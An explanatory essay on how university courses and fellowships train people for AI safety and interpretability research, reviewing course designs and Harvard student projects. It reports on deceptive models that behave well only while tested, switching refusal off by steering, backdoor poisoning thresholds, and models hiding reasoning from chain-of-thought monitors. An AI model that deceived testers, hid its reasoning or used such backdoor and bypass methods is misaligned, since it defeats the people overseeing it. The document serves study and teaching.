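# University coursework as a route into AI safety and interpretability research

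## How does someone get from a classroom into AI safety research?

AI safety research aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Newcomers enter the field through reading groups, university courses, fellowships, doctorates and jobs. Fellowships are funded programmes, usually outside a degree, in which newcomers do research under a mentor for weeks or months. Universities have taught AI safety since at least 2016. In 2025 and 2026, Harvard, Northeastern and Stanford added courses in which students replicate published experiments or carry out their own research projects within one term.

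### What the field studies

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the broad definition given above, under which any project aimed at reducing harm from AI belongs to the field. They think it needs defending because many researchers reserve the label for catastrophic risks from future systems, or treat the field as a branch of safety engineering, which makes work on bias, privacy or misinformation look marginal. The choice of definition matters to a student because the boundaries of a discipline affect what its members read and who they work with.

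A typical safety question is whether anyone can make a model robust to people who tamper with its inputs without making it less capable on ordinary ones. Boaz Barak, who taught Harvard's course in autumn 2025, listed this question in his *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*. Companies train their models to refuse certain requests, and attackers look for ways round the refusal. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sophisticated attackers who get ten attempts still succeed about half the time.

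Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what their developers or users intend. The standard example of a failure is a video game agent that researchers trained to collect a coin. The coin always sat at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to move right instead. The two behaviors looked the same during training, but when the researchers moved the coin, the agent went the wrong way. Levine (2026) turns this into an exact problem in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey written to recruit mathematicians. If the designers place the coin at random in a small fraction of training episodes, how does the probability that the trained network still follows the wrong rule depend on that fraction? Nobody knows the answer for networks of finite size, even in a one-dimensional version of the game.

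Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output. It matters for AI safety because testing behaviour may not be enough for a system capable of deception, which could behave well for as long as someone is testing it. One concrete interpretability question, which has a partial answer, is where the difference between answering a request and refusing it lies among the millions of numbers a chat model computes.

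### Activations, probes, steering, fine-tuning and open weights

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input. They change with every input, whereas the network's weights, or parameters, stay fixed once training ends. When a model processes the last word of the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table", an example of Levine's, the activations at any given layer form a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers, which can be called *h*.

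A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from activations. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum of the entries of *h* and predicts that the subject of the sentence is plural ("keys") if the sum is above a threshold, and singular if it is below. If the predictions are accurate on new sentences, information about grammatical number is present in *h*, but the model may not use it. To find out, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by replacing part of *h* with its values from a different sentence and checking whether the output changes.

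Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a chosen vector to its activations, without retraining it. In the same sentence, a vector *v* steers toward the plural if replacing *h* with *h* + *v* makes "are" more probable as the next word relative to "is". In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that, in several publicly released chat models, the presence of a single direction in the activations predicts whether the model will refuse, and adding or subtracting that direction switches refusal on or off. This is the partial answer promised above, and it is unusually clean. Levine describes steering in general as often brittle and unreliable.

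Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Unlike steering, it changes the model's weights. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions or decline dangerous requests, but it can also have unintended effects. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. Barak made replicating a variant of this result the entry task for the Harvard course.

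An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. A student who has downloaded one can record its activations, add vectors to them, or fine-tune the model on their own dataset. Users of closed commercial chatbots can typically only send and receive text, with no access to *h*, so most of the experiments just described depend on open weights. The open models available to students are reasonably current. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

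### The usual stages

A reading group requires the least work. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) meets weekly for eight weeks in small sections led by experienced teaching assistants, with no work between meetings. Topics include the basics of machine learning, deception, power-seeking, export controls and liability law. Participants finish able to follow the field's arguments and knowing a few other people who can, but they have not yet done any research.

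A research course is a for-credit course graded mainly on a research project. Students need a technical background and a term of steady work. Northeastern University (2026) requires linear algebra, probability, deep learning and programming, and has students work in teams towards a paper suitable for a major machine-learning conference. Admission can also be an obstacle. Stanford (2026) received more than 200 applications for the first offering of its interpretability course and could not take everyone because it lacked enough staff, project mentors and computing power. Students finish with a completed project and usually a supervisor who has watched them work and can vouch for them.

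Fellowships are more selective and offer closer supervision. The best known is MATS, originally the ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme. Its call for applicants, *SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort*, offered seminars, workshops and an independent research project mentored by an alignment researcher. Applicants had to answer "potentially hard" questions set by the mentors. Levine recommends MATS or SPAR, a similar mentoring programme, for a newcomer's first research project, and the ARENA curriculum for learning the engineering skills it requires.

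A doctorate takes years, and much of the training is informal. In a progress report (CHAI (2020)), the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley listed its formal training as advising, weekly seminars, graduate courses that students take or help to teach, and supervising interns. Its doctoral students placed a higher value on mentoring one another and working in the same building as a large AI laboratory. Rohin Shah's path through the centre was fairly direct. Shah began a doctorate in programming-language theory, switched to AI safety and joined the centre in 2017, and had accepted a research post at DeepMind by 2020.

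Few people go through all of these stages in order. Rocket, Gil and colleagues report that 10 per cent of scholars in the summer 2023 MATS programme were in the middle of a doctorate and 13 per cent had finished one, so a good number had already reached the stage the fellowship supposedly prepares people for. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report that 48 per cent of scholars in the next programme were still pursuing a degree. The categories also overlap. UC Berkeley's *AI Interpretability* (2026) is a graduate reading group, but a limited number of members can earn two units of credit by attending regularly and doing a group project. At Northeastern, each team includes a doctoral student from a field outside computer science, who already has research training when they start working on interpretability.

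### From the first courses to the research courses

Several university courses on AI safety came before Berkeley's "Safety and Control for Artificial General Intelligence", the autumn 2018 course taught by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell that sometimes looks like the natural starting point. CHAI dates an earlier Berkeley course, "Human-Compatible AI", taught by Russell and Anca Dragan, to spring 2016. That August, Leike (2016) published *AI safety syllabus*, a reading guide for people who wanted to work on the technical side. In the autumn, the University of California, Santa Barbara ran an hour-long weekly seminar (UCSB (2016)) that opened with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the paper that set much of the field's early technical agenda. Columbia's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Policy* (2018) and Stanford's seminar *CS 521* followed in spring 2018.

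Which of these courses count as AI safety depends on the definition. The Santa Barbara seminar paired safety with bias in machine learning, and Columbia's course covered fairness, privacy and unemployment alongside Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. All of this is AI safety under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's conception, but perhaps only half of it is under the narrower usage. Columbia's students had to write a research paper of ten to twelve pages or complete a coding project.

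Outside the universities, volunteers ran the first AI Safety Camp in Gran Canaria from 12 to 22 April 2018. According to the organisers (AISC), twenty participants worked in five teams. They had chosen their topics and done the background reading online in the weeks before, to keep the ten days free for research.

In late 2020, the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge, England, was a discussion group whose members had very uneven knowledge, and promising newcomers tended to stop attending. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, offered to organize the readings into a curriculum, which became AGI Safety Fundamentals. Ten leaders of local groups tried it first, between January and March 2021, and could then teach it to others. That summer, 168 people took it online, with an optional project of about ten hours at the end.

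MATS followed in the winter of 2021–22. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative set it up as a trial with one mentor, Evan Hubinger. The participants' last task was to explain and extend an existing piece of alignment writing. By the autumn of 2022, MATS had seventeen mentors.

The research courses came later still. Harvard taught *CS 2881R*, a graduate course on alignment and safety, in autumn 2025, and the Northeastern and Stanford courses ran in spring 2026. These courses are less novel than they may seem, given what Columbia asked for in 2018. The biggest change is in the standard, since student papers at Northeastern are meant for the same conferences as professional researchers' work. Open-weight models have also made suitable research material available to students.

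### Papers, people and a wider field

People in AI safety often call this set of programmes a pipeline, but the term doesn't specify what the programmes are meant to produce. It could be papers, trained people, or a wider field, with more researchers and institutions taking the subject seriously. Organisers tend to report all of these together. For example, one sentence in *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs*, which covers the camp's 2025 edition, lists published papers, community resources, follow-up grants and moves into full-time work.

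The quality of a programme's papers, how much its students learn, and whether they go on to work in AI safety each need separate evidence. A paper is good if its result is new and holds up when someone else repeats the experiment, even if the mentor chose the question and did the difficult analysis while the students learned little. A student can also learn a great deal from a project that fails. The *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* found that 78 per cent of the 72 former scholars who answered a survey were working on alignment or on the related problem of controlling AI systems. This figure does not measure the quality of their papers or show what they would have done without the fellowship.

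It is hard to tell how much a course contributed even to a clear success like Jaime Fernández Fisac's career. CHAI traces his interest in the centre's work to Russell's 2016 course. He completed a doctorate in 2019 and became an assistant professor at Princeton. Of the 21 papers he had published since July 2016, 12 were on topics close to the centre's aims. The course may well have changed what he worked on, but he would probably have become a researcher without it.

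Other numbers also reflect the field's growth, such as the 200 applications at Stanford and attendance at the Berkeley centre's annual workshop, which rose from 30 in 2017 to 150 in 2020, when it was held online. These numbers measure interest, but not whether the people interested are good at research or go on to do it.

The aims can also compete within a programme. The founders of AI Safety Camp wanted to produce papers and new researchers. They said they were not trying to persuade anyone that the subject mattered, and they took people who already believed it did. The Berkeley centre's goals included recruiting interested outsiders and making the subject respectable to other AI researchers. The number of sceptics won over would therefore be a poor measure of the camp's success.

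## How is a course built so that students do research within one term?

A university term lasts between ten and fifteen weeks. In that time, a student who may never have done research has to learn the methods, find a question, run experiments and write up the result, usually while taking several other courses. Few beginners could do all of that well, so teachers have to find ways to save time. Harvard tested students' technical skills the summer before and had them start from others' published results. Northeastern started projects in the first week and put an experienced researcher on every team. Stanford did not ask students to find anything new. Princeton, which ran the earliest of the four courses, based more than a third of the grade on arguing about papers.

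### Harvard: replicate first, then extend

Boaz Barak's CS 2881R met on Thursdays in autumn 2025 for two and three-quarter hours. An interest form drew 274 replies, and the class ended up with 65 students. Applicants had until 4 August, a month before term, to fine-tune a model to reproduce emergent misalignment. *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* says that the class was capped to protect the quality of discussion and because compute was short, and that handing in the task did not guarantee a place. The staff also considered each applicant's interest and background.

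An entry assignment of this kind saves teaching time, because instructors don't have to spend September explaining how to fine-tune a model. It also selects for people willing to give up part of their summer for a course that might not admit them. Some of them were already interested in the field. Three undergraduates, Chooi, Siwek and Wang, wrote up the first lecture, and Chooi was already helping to run Harvard's student AI safety group.

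Before each session the students read papers on Perusall, a website where they could comment on a text and answer one another. Barak or a guest then lectured, and in most weeks a group of about four volunteers presented a small experiment on the topic. Harvard's plan for the second week, on how companies train language models, shows the scale of these experiments. The group takes the names of 10,000 well-known people and gives each name *i* a score *P*ᵢ. It then begins the model's prompt with "You are", followed by a name drawn at random, where name *i* has probability

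exp(*P*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*P*ⱼ).

A training algorithm raises the scores of names that precede better answers on a benchmark, so those names come up more often. The experiment is small because the algorithm adjusts only these scores, not the language model. The result would be clear and worth knowing even if no name helped.

Barak had worried that a group would not have time to do anything worthwhile, but by late September he was pleasantly surprised (boazbarak, 2025, *Learnings from AI safety course so far*). He also thought that students gained from presenting their failures, because researchers too often hear only about the finished product. But the presentations carried no credit, so the part of the course closest to everyday research was voluntary.

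The first graded research was a midterm "mini-project". Students chose one of five papers, recreated a result from it, and then changed something, such as the model, the dataset or the wording of the prompts.

Recreating a paper's headline figure suits a course because it is hard to do but easy to grade. Suppose the figure plots how often a model gives harmful answers against the share of bad examples in its training data. To redraw it, a student has to prepare the data, train several copies of the model, ask each one the same questions, and classify the answers by the paper's method. A serious mistake at any step will probably change the curve, so the grader can start by comparing the student's curve with the published one instead of retracing the steps. The published figure serves as an answer key that the staff did not have to write, which helps considerably when four teaching fellows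 (Harvard's term for teaching assistants) have 65 students.

Checking a student's result against the published figure has limits. Many researchers publish their code, and a student who runs it unaltered will get the right curve without learning much. Requiring students to change the experiment partly solves this, since there is no published figure for the altered version, although AI coding agents now make both the replication and the change easier. When the curves do not match, the figure alone cannot show whether the student made a mistake or the original result is fragile. Someone also has to decide how close the match must be. One Harvard group was unsure and had to ask the staff shortly before the deadline.

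The final project began in early November. Most students worked in groups of two to four. About two weeks after receiving the assignment, each group had to hand in a one-page proposal and meet once with a teaching fellow for about half an hour. A group could extend a replication or attempt something more open-ended. For open-ended projects, the staff paid most attention to how the result might reduce harm, how carefully the students had planned their measurements, and how well they knew the existing work. A paper of five to ten pages, in the format of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, was due on 3 December. This left only two or three weeks after the proposal, including Thanksgiving, for the experiments and the writing. A week after the deadline, the students brought printed posters to class.

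Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025) lists nineteen final projects, on subjects as different as invented case law in legal complaints and hidden traits that one model passes to another. The staff circulated a long list of ideas, some from outside researchers, but only about five projects came from it. Most groups found their own question despite the short timetable.

### What Harvard's students thought of it

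In the official evaluation, Harvard (2025) received responses from 44 of the 65 students. The 35 who rated the course overall, 54 per cent of the class, gave it a mean of 4.43 out of 5, against a department mean of 3.99. Twenty-three gave it the top mark. For the whole class to have averaged no more than the department mean, the 30 students who did not rate it would have had to average about 3.5, which is possible but would mean they liked the course much less than their classmates did. It seems safe to conclude that the course was popular, at least with students who had done homework in August to get in.

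Students rated the feedback on their work lower, with a mean of 3.59 from 32 responses, slightly under the department's 3.68. Nine of them called it fair or unsatisfactory. Written comments ranged from "Barely any feedback" to praise for detailed remarks on the projects. Only one meeting was compulsory, so the feedback a group got probably depended largely on which teaching fellow it met and how often it came back.

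The most common practical complaint was that the projects began too late. Several students wanted to hear about the final project earlier so that they could attempt something more ambitious. One had not budgeted time for another team project because none was on the CS 2881R syllabus at the start of term. Harvard's course page had left the assignments to "be determined later". Students also complained that requirements changed at less than a week's notice, and that they had to follow the course across Slack, Perusall, Google Forms and a personal website. Most of these problems are to be expected in a course's first year.

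The late start looks worse given the students' workload. They reported an average of about five and a half hours a week outside class. Ten of the 32 who rated the difficulty called the course easy or very easy, five called it difficult, and nobody chose very difficult. One student reported working an hour or two in most weeks, and ten to fifteen hours in all on projects and experiments. Many students therefore had time to spare in September and October, and then had to fit a research project into the last few weeks. Several asked for more mini-projects. Barak had feared early on that students would not get enough hands-on experience, but found it hard to set weekly homework for a course that ranged from training algorithms to economics and regulation.

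Students rated the course highly as preparation for research. When asked whether it included assignments that could grow into talks or publications, 23 of 29 chose "excellent". Eighteen of 32 said the course had affected their plans for study or work "quite a bit" or "very much". Students recorded these intentions at the end of an enjoyable term, and some may fade.

The harshest comment came from a student who thought the course treated the AI industry's own safety research "as gospel". Barak also works at OpenAI, which he disclosed on the course page, and many of the guest speakers came from AI companies. The same student wanted more time to challenge the speakers, and thought that putting nearly every session on YouTube discouraged controversy. This was a minority view. Of the 29 students who answered a question about expressing their opinions on controversial topics, 27 said they felt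 comfortable doing so. But their answers don't show whether they had enough chances to speak, and other students also asked for more discussion.

The course ran again in autumn 2026. Barak (2026) has published notes on its lectures, written by groups of three to six students, who range from second-year undergraduates to students taking a joint engineering and business degree. The new edition had a separate session on the ability of AI systems to carry out cyberattacks, and it covered recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, in the fourth lecture instead of the sixth. The academic economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones replaced OpenAI's chief economist for the economics lecture, which partly addresses the complaint about industry's influence. Harvard compiled the 2025 evaluations on 24 December, so it is too early to know whether the 2026 students are happier with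 their projects.

### Northeastern: start the project in the first week

Students in Neural Mechanics, a course at Northeastern, began their projects almost immediately. The course ran from 8 January to 22 April 2026 and covered how language models represent concepts from fields outside computer science. Each team included a doctoral student from one of those fields, at least one graduate student in computer science or machine learning, and a mentor from David Bau's interpretability laboratory (Northeastern University, 2026).

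The domain expert is there to help choose the question. According to *Week 0*, the course's opening lesson, people now use language models in medicine, law and science, but interpretability researchers mostly study questions that interest other machine-learning researchers and have weak intuitions about what matters in other fields. If a legal scholar on the team gets excited about an idea, the computer scientists learn that it may matter in law, which they could not have worked out alone. Few people have looked for legal or musical concepts inside a language model, so a team is also less likely to discover in week ten that someone has already published its result.

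Students had one week to form teams, think of two or three candidate concepts and write a pitch of one or two pages. *Week 0* suggested several topics, including the legal concept of burden of proof. Each team then presented its idea for five minutes, and the class judged whether it was feasible, interesting, novel, ethical and relevant (the FINER test, which comes from clinical research).

The project is feasible if the team can find a model that handles the concept, can inspect the model's internals, and sees some early sign of the concept in them. A model that cannot tell the criminal standard of proof from the civil one would be a poor choice. The question is interesting if both lawyers and machine-learning researchers would care about the answer, and more so if the finding would extend to other concepts. It is novel if nobody has answered it. The ethical test is whether the work would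 mainly help people do harm. To judge relevance, the team asks what the answer would change in the field or wherever people use these models.

Feasibility probably matters most in a course, because a team that picks a concept its model has never learned may lose a month before finding out. To guard against this, Northeastern's course required teams to test their models on the concept and report which model they would use by the third week.

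After that, students learned a method each Tuesday and presented their work on their own projects each Thursday. They began with the logit lens, which shows the word a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. They then studied steering, followed by how to build test datasets and the geometry of activations. In week five they learned to find the parts of a network that cause an output, and in week six they learned to train probes and how probes can mislead. Later weeks covered the influence of individual input words and how to trace whole mechanisms, or circuits. Each method came with a project milestone, so teams learned about probes in the same week they had to train one.

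An older experiment in *Week 0* shows what the students were working towards. In 2019 Bau and colleagues studied a network that had learned to generate pictures of bedrooms. They generated one picture containing a lamp and marked the pixels that the lamp lit. Then they regenerated the picture with each of about 9,000 neurons switched off in turn, and ranked the neurons by how much the marked pixels changed. The top-ranked neuron also turned the lights on and off in other bedrooms. A student project can follow the same steps with a concept in text. The final check on new cases is essential because the first result may be a quirk of one example.

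Teams also started writing early. They opened a shared file for the paper in week five and drafted an introduction in week seven, although the lesson on how to write a paper did not come until week eleven. They spent weeks nine and ten repeating their findings with larger models or more varied data, then reviewed one another's drafts, presented their best evidence and edited. *Week 0* defines success as a rigorous investigation, whatever the result, and describes carefully validated negative results as publishable. That may be optimistic about conference reviewers, but it is good policy for a course because a team with an April deadline and no effect to show would otherwise be tempted to claim one its evidence didn't support.

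Students at Northeastern therefore had the whole term for one project, with a lab member on their team throughout, but they all worked on the same kind of question with the same family of methods. The connection with safety can also be loose, since a study of how a model represents musical harmony may be good interpretability research without reducing any harm from AI. The course is also hard to enlarge, because a class the size of Harvard's, in teams of three, would need about 22 mentors from the lab.

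### Stanford and Princeton: explaining papers and arguing about them

Stanford's CS 221M ran for only ten weeks, from 30 March to 3 June 2026. Students spent the first five learning methods by working through interactive notebooks (documents that mix explanation with runnable code). Four weeks of guest lectures followed, and then the final presentations. According to the *CS 221M Mechanistic Interpretability Syllabus*, implementing part of a published paper counted for 75 per cent of the grade. The other 25 per cent was for participation, and students got full marks for it if they attended regularly and reported their absences.

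According to the Stanford syllabus, most interpretability papers already come with code for reproducing them, so students do not have to replicate a whole paper. They rebuild one key figure and write a walk-through of the motivation, methods and analysis behind it. The staff check whether the students reproduced the figure and whether a classmate could get the gist of the paper from the code and explanation. Harvard dealt with copied code by having students change the experiment. Stanford instead requires a clear explanation, which is harder to copy than a figure but takes longer to grade.

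Stanford encouraged groups of two or three and assigned each group a mentor, either a doctoral student or an industry researcher in interpretability. Groups were scheduled to check in on 13 May, three weeks before they presented. This is the safest of the four designs for a beginner, because the answer is known to exist and someone experienced can help. However, students don't get to choose a question or work on one that may have no answer. They can earn full marks without discovering anything, so the course prepares them for research more than it gives them experience of it.

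Peter Henderson's seminar at Princeton came first, in spring 2025, and Barak gave a guest lecture there six months before starting the Harvard course. Princeton University's *COS 598A* (2025) allotted 35 per cent of the grade to debates about papers, 15 per cent to participation and 50 per cent to a project. In a debate, one student presented a paper, two argued that a conference should accept it and two argued against. Critics who called the experiments unconvincing had to name the experiment that was missing. The rest of the class scored the paper before and after the debate, on the scale that conference reviewers use.

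This trains students to ask whether a result supports a paper's claim, which they may never do when they spend weeks replicating the result. The debates also prepare students for the project, because identifying an experiment missing from someone else's paper is good practice for planning their own. But the debates take time. Reading and discussion made up half the grade, and the timetable, unlike Stanford's or Northeastern's, had no weekly lessons in running experiments.

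For the project, teams of two or three wrote a grant-style proposal of three or four pages by 7 March. It had to state the hypothesis, the data, models and measurements, any pilot results, and the expected obstacles. The presentation followed on 23 April and the paper on 6 May, almost nine weeks after the proposal.

### The four designs compared

| Course | Admission | Team | Time for the project | Mentor contact | Final product |
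|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard CS 2881R, autumn 2025 | Interest form and a replication, due a month before term | Usually 2–4 students | About a month, after a smaller replication | One compulsory meeting with a teaching fellow; office hours | Paper of 5–10 pages and a poster |
| Northeastern Neural Mechanics, spring 2026 | Prerequisites in mathematics, deep learning and programming | About 3: a domain expert, a computer scientist and a lab mentor | The whole term, about 15 weeks | Mentor on the team; class updates most Thursdays | Paper aimed at a major machine-learning conference |
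| Stanford CS 221M, spring 2026 | Application | 2–3 students encouraged | Part of a ten-week term, with a check-in three weeks before the end | A doctoral or industry researcher for each group | Explained re-implementation of one key figure; presentation |
| Princeton COS 598A, spring 2025 | No entry assignment on the course page | 2–3 students | Almost nine weeks from proposal to paper | Office hours with the instructor and two assistants | Paper and presentation |

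Northeastern's design is the strongest of the four at showing students what it is like when an experiment does not work and nobody knows why. Students find this out by spending fifteen weeks on an unanswered question, but not by explaining another researcher's figure. Student ratings would not show which design is best, even if all four courses published them, because students are rating different things and may be equally satisfied with either kind of work. Northeastern's design is also the one that the fewest universities could copy, since it depends on a laboratory with enough members to join every team.

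Harvard's design is easier to copy because a handful of teaching fellows do most of the supervision, and published papers provide both the exercises and the means of grading them. Its main fault, the late start, would also be easy to correct. If Harvard had asked for proposals in early October, as Princeton did about five weeks into its term, students would have had roughly two months for their experiments, and the teaching fellows would have had the same number of proposals to read.

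## What have course projects found, and how good is the work?

Most of the evidence comes from Harvard, which put its students' work online. *Student Final Projects* (2025) gives an abstract for each of the nineteen projects from the first offering of CS 2881R. Five groups repeated a published experiment and extended it. One of them reran a test of whether chatbots encourage users' delusions, then tried three ways of preventing it. Eight groups measured something new about existing models, such as how often they invent case law, and six built or adapted a method, such as a faster attack on a model's refusals. Some projects could fit more than one category, since a group that stress-tests someone else's method is also taking new measurements.

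At least two of the nineteen projects became preprints, papers posted online without waiting for peer review. Three Harvard undergraduates wrote one. The other has eight authors, most from outside Harvard, and may not have started in the course.

An abstract is a poor guide to whether a result is right. A result is more credible if the students took enough measurements to rule out luck, included a control (a comparison case in which the effect should be absent), and tried more than one model. It is also more credible if anyone outside the course has reviewed the work or used it since.

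### Can a language model notice a change in its own activations?

In October 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported that the company's Claude models can sometimes notice when a researcher tampers with their activations, an ability he called introspective awareness. If the ability were reliable, developers could ask a model whether it was following a harmful plan and put some trust in the answer. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (Hahami, Jain and Sinha, 2025) tested how robust the result was, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta.

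The experiment uses a form of steering called concept injection. To get a vector for "satellites", the students recorded the model's activations at one layer while it processed a prompt containing that word, then subtracted its average activations for unrelated words such as "desks" and "gondolas". The difference should capture whatever is distinctive about satellites. For an abstract concept such as betrayal, they took the average activations for twenty sentences about betrayal and subtracted the average for twenty contrasting sentences. They then scaled the vector to length one, giving *v*. While the model was answering a question, they replaced its activations *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α is the strength of the injection.

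Following Anthropic's method, the students told the model that they could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so in half the trials. They asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. The model succeeded only if it answered coherently, reported an injected thought and named the right concept. It also had to report the thought before naming the concept, or at the same time, because an injected vector makes the model more likely to say the concept's name. A second language model graded the answers.

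According to *Introspection or entropy?*, a blog post about the same experiment, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 had succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. The students' much smaller model also reached 20 per cent. They then put the question in other ways, with these results:

| What the model had to do | Chance level | Best setting | All settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the injection and name the concept | About 0% | 20% | 3.3% |
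| Say what concept it is thinking about | About 0% | 20% | 1.7% |
| Pick the concept from ten options | 10% | 18.2% | 2.3% |
| Pick the concept from two options | 50% | 55.6% | 24.2% |
| Judge whether a named concept was injected | 50% | 60% | 19.6% |
| Judge the strength, from four categories | 25% | 70% | 18.3% |

Hahami and colleagues concluded that the ability is real but fragile, since a model that can name an injected concept unprompted should easily pick it from a list of two. When they injected two concepts at once, the model never identified both. They were more impressed by its 70 per cent score on injection strength, which they took as evidence of partial introspection.

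The exact match with Anthropic's figure means little. The students used ten concepts, and two successes in ten trials would be compatible with a true rate between about 3 and 56 per cent. They also tried 48 combinations of layer, strength and other settings and reported the best. Anthropic's 20 per cent also came from its best setting, but the best result from many small samples is especially likely to be high by chance.

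The result on strength has a worse problem, because the best setting fixed α at 9, so the right answer was always "moderate". A model that gave that answer every time would have scored 100 per cent at that setting, and 33 per cent across the three strengths the students used, without sensing the strength at all. The actual rate across all settings was 18.3 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Counting garbled answers as failures lowered that figure, but it still doesn't support the claim that the model can reliably judge strength. To support it, the students would have had to show that the model's answers rose and fell with α at a single layer.

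The yes-or-no question seems to lack a control. The paper lists injection strengths of 4, 9 and 16, but not zero. If the students ran only those, they injected something in every trial, so the correct answer was always yes and a model that tends to say yes would have done well.

*Introspection or entropy?* reports such a habit in open models. Injecting a concept made the models more likely to answer "yes" even to questions like whether the Earth is flat, so a "yes" to the question about injected thoughts is weak evidence that a model has noticed anything. Experiments on larger open models have also found that some detect an injection but misidentify its content, most often guessing "apple".

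Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, report more positive results in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. Models detected injections at moderate rates across many different prompts and never reported one that had not happened. The ability was strongest when the model played its usual assistant character, and the researchers infer that it comes mostly from the later stages of training. Their result conflicts with the students' finding that small changes to the prompt make the effect disappear, though differences between the models may explain this. The zero false-positive rate does not fully rule out a bias towards "yes", because it was measured on trials without an injection and the bias appears on trials with one.

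The students advise that nobody should yet rely on a model's reports about itself as a safety measure, and this advice holds up better than their evidence for partial introspection. They also deserve credit for printing the rates across all settings next to the best ones and for releasing their code, because readers could not otherwise find the problem with the 70 per cent figure. By March 2026 they had revised the paper and renamed it *Detecting the Disturbance*. Few term papers get even the modest reuse of a citation, but *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), to which David Bau of Northeastern contributed, cites the new version.

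### 175 models and one threshold

Another Harvard group designed a much better experiment. They wanted to know what share of a model's training data an attacker would have to fill with corrupted examples to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. They fine-tuned 175 copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on data with sixteen different shares of corrupted examples, an average of about eleven copies per share.

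This is a dose-response study, like those pharmacologists run to find the dose of a drug that produces half its full effect. The backdoor activated half the time at a dose of 3.60 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 3.33 to 3.82), and the activation rate changed sharply around that point. Near the threshold, identical training data produced a backdoor in some runs but not in others.

The group could see that last result only because they repeated each condition. With one model for each share, they would have drawn a jagged curve and perhaps invented an explanation for its shape. The repetition also makes the narrow interval believable, and few of the other abstracts describe nearly as much.

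However, the interval describes only one model and one way of training it, and a percentage may be the wrong unit. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports a larger study by OATML, an Oxford research group, with Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. About the same small number of corrupt documents was enough to poison a model with 600 million parameters and one with 13 billion, although the larger model had trained on more than twenty times as much data. In that study, the effect depended on the number of corrupt documents rather than their share of the data. Fine-tuning may work differently. To find out, the students would have had to repeat their experiment with training sets of several sizes, because the number and the share rise together in a set of fixed size.

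### A paper with seven outside authors

The other preprint appears on Harvard's list as "House, G.P.T.". Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read this text, called a chain of thought, for signs of bad intentions. That works only if the model uses the text to reach its answer. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) proposes three checks. The first removes the reasoning. If the model still gives the same answer with high confidence, it may have written the reasoning as a justification after the fact. The second rewords the reasoning, which should not make the model's answers worse unless it has encoded information in its choice of words. The third substitutes reasoning about an unrelated problem. If the model still gets the answer, it must be doing the reasoning that matters somewhere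 other than in the visible text.

Each check produces a score. If *p* is the probability of the answer with the reasoning and *q* the probability without it, the score for necessity is

(log *p* − log *q*) / −(log *p* + log *q*).

The formula gives zero when the reasoning makes no difference and approaches 1 as *q* falls towards zero. Because it compares logarithms, it is very sensitive when the model is nearly certain. A drop from 90 to 10 per cent gives a suitably high 0.91, but a drop from 99 to 90 per cent still gives 0.83, although the model hardly needed the reasoning.

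Liu and colleagues tested the scores by training faulty versions of one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, on three kinds of puzzle, with 5,000 examples of each. One version wrote its reasoning in code, one reasoned about the wrong puzzle, and one received the answer in advance. They compared these with a version without the faults, which is a proper control, and each fault generally changed the score designed to detect it.

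One of these tests was too easy. Liu and colleagues removed the reasoning of the model that had been given the answer, but they left the answer in its prompt, so it could still respond correctly. Developers worry more about a model that settles on an answer privately and then writes a plausible argument for it, and this experiment does not show whether the score would detect that.

The group evidently kept checking its results after the course, and its conclusions changed. The abstract on Harvard's list describes the warning signs as strongest early in training. In the February 2026 preprint, this is true mainly of the rewording check, and one of the other signs may need longer training to appear.

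It is less clear how much of the work came out of the course. Manqing Liu is the only author with a Harvard affiliation. The others are from Imperial College London and organisations including ERA Cambridge and Geodesic Research. In a blog post, *what can wittgenstein teach us about llm safety research*, Liu calls entering AI safety the biggest event of 2025 and mentions designing the scores with collaborators at Geodesic, but does not say whether that work began before September. The course may have given Liu a deadline and some feedback for a project already under way. The paper is therefore best left out of any count used to measure the course's success, or at least counted separately.

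### How the other projects fare

A project on subliminal learning illustrates the risk of using a single training method. In subliminal learning, one model passes a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data. For example, a model with a preference for owls generates lists of numbers, and a second model fine-tuned on those lists develops the same preference. Boonbandansook, Chooi and colleagues found in *Mechanisms of Subliminal Learning* that a prompt could have a similar effect. When they told a model to love a number associated with a certain animal, the probability that it named that animal as its favourite rose from 1 to 93 per cent. They also traced the effect of fine-tuning to the network's first layer.

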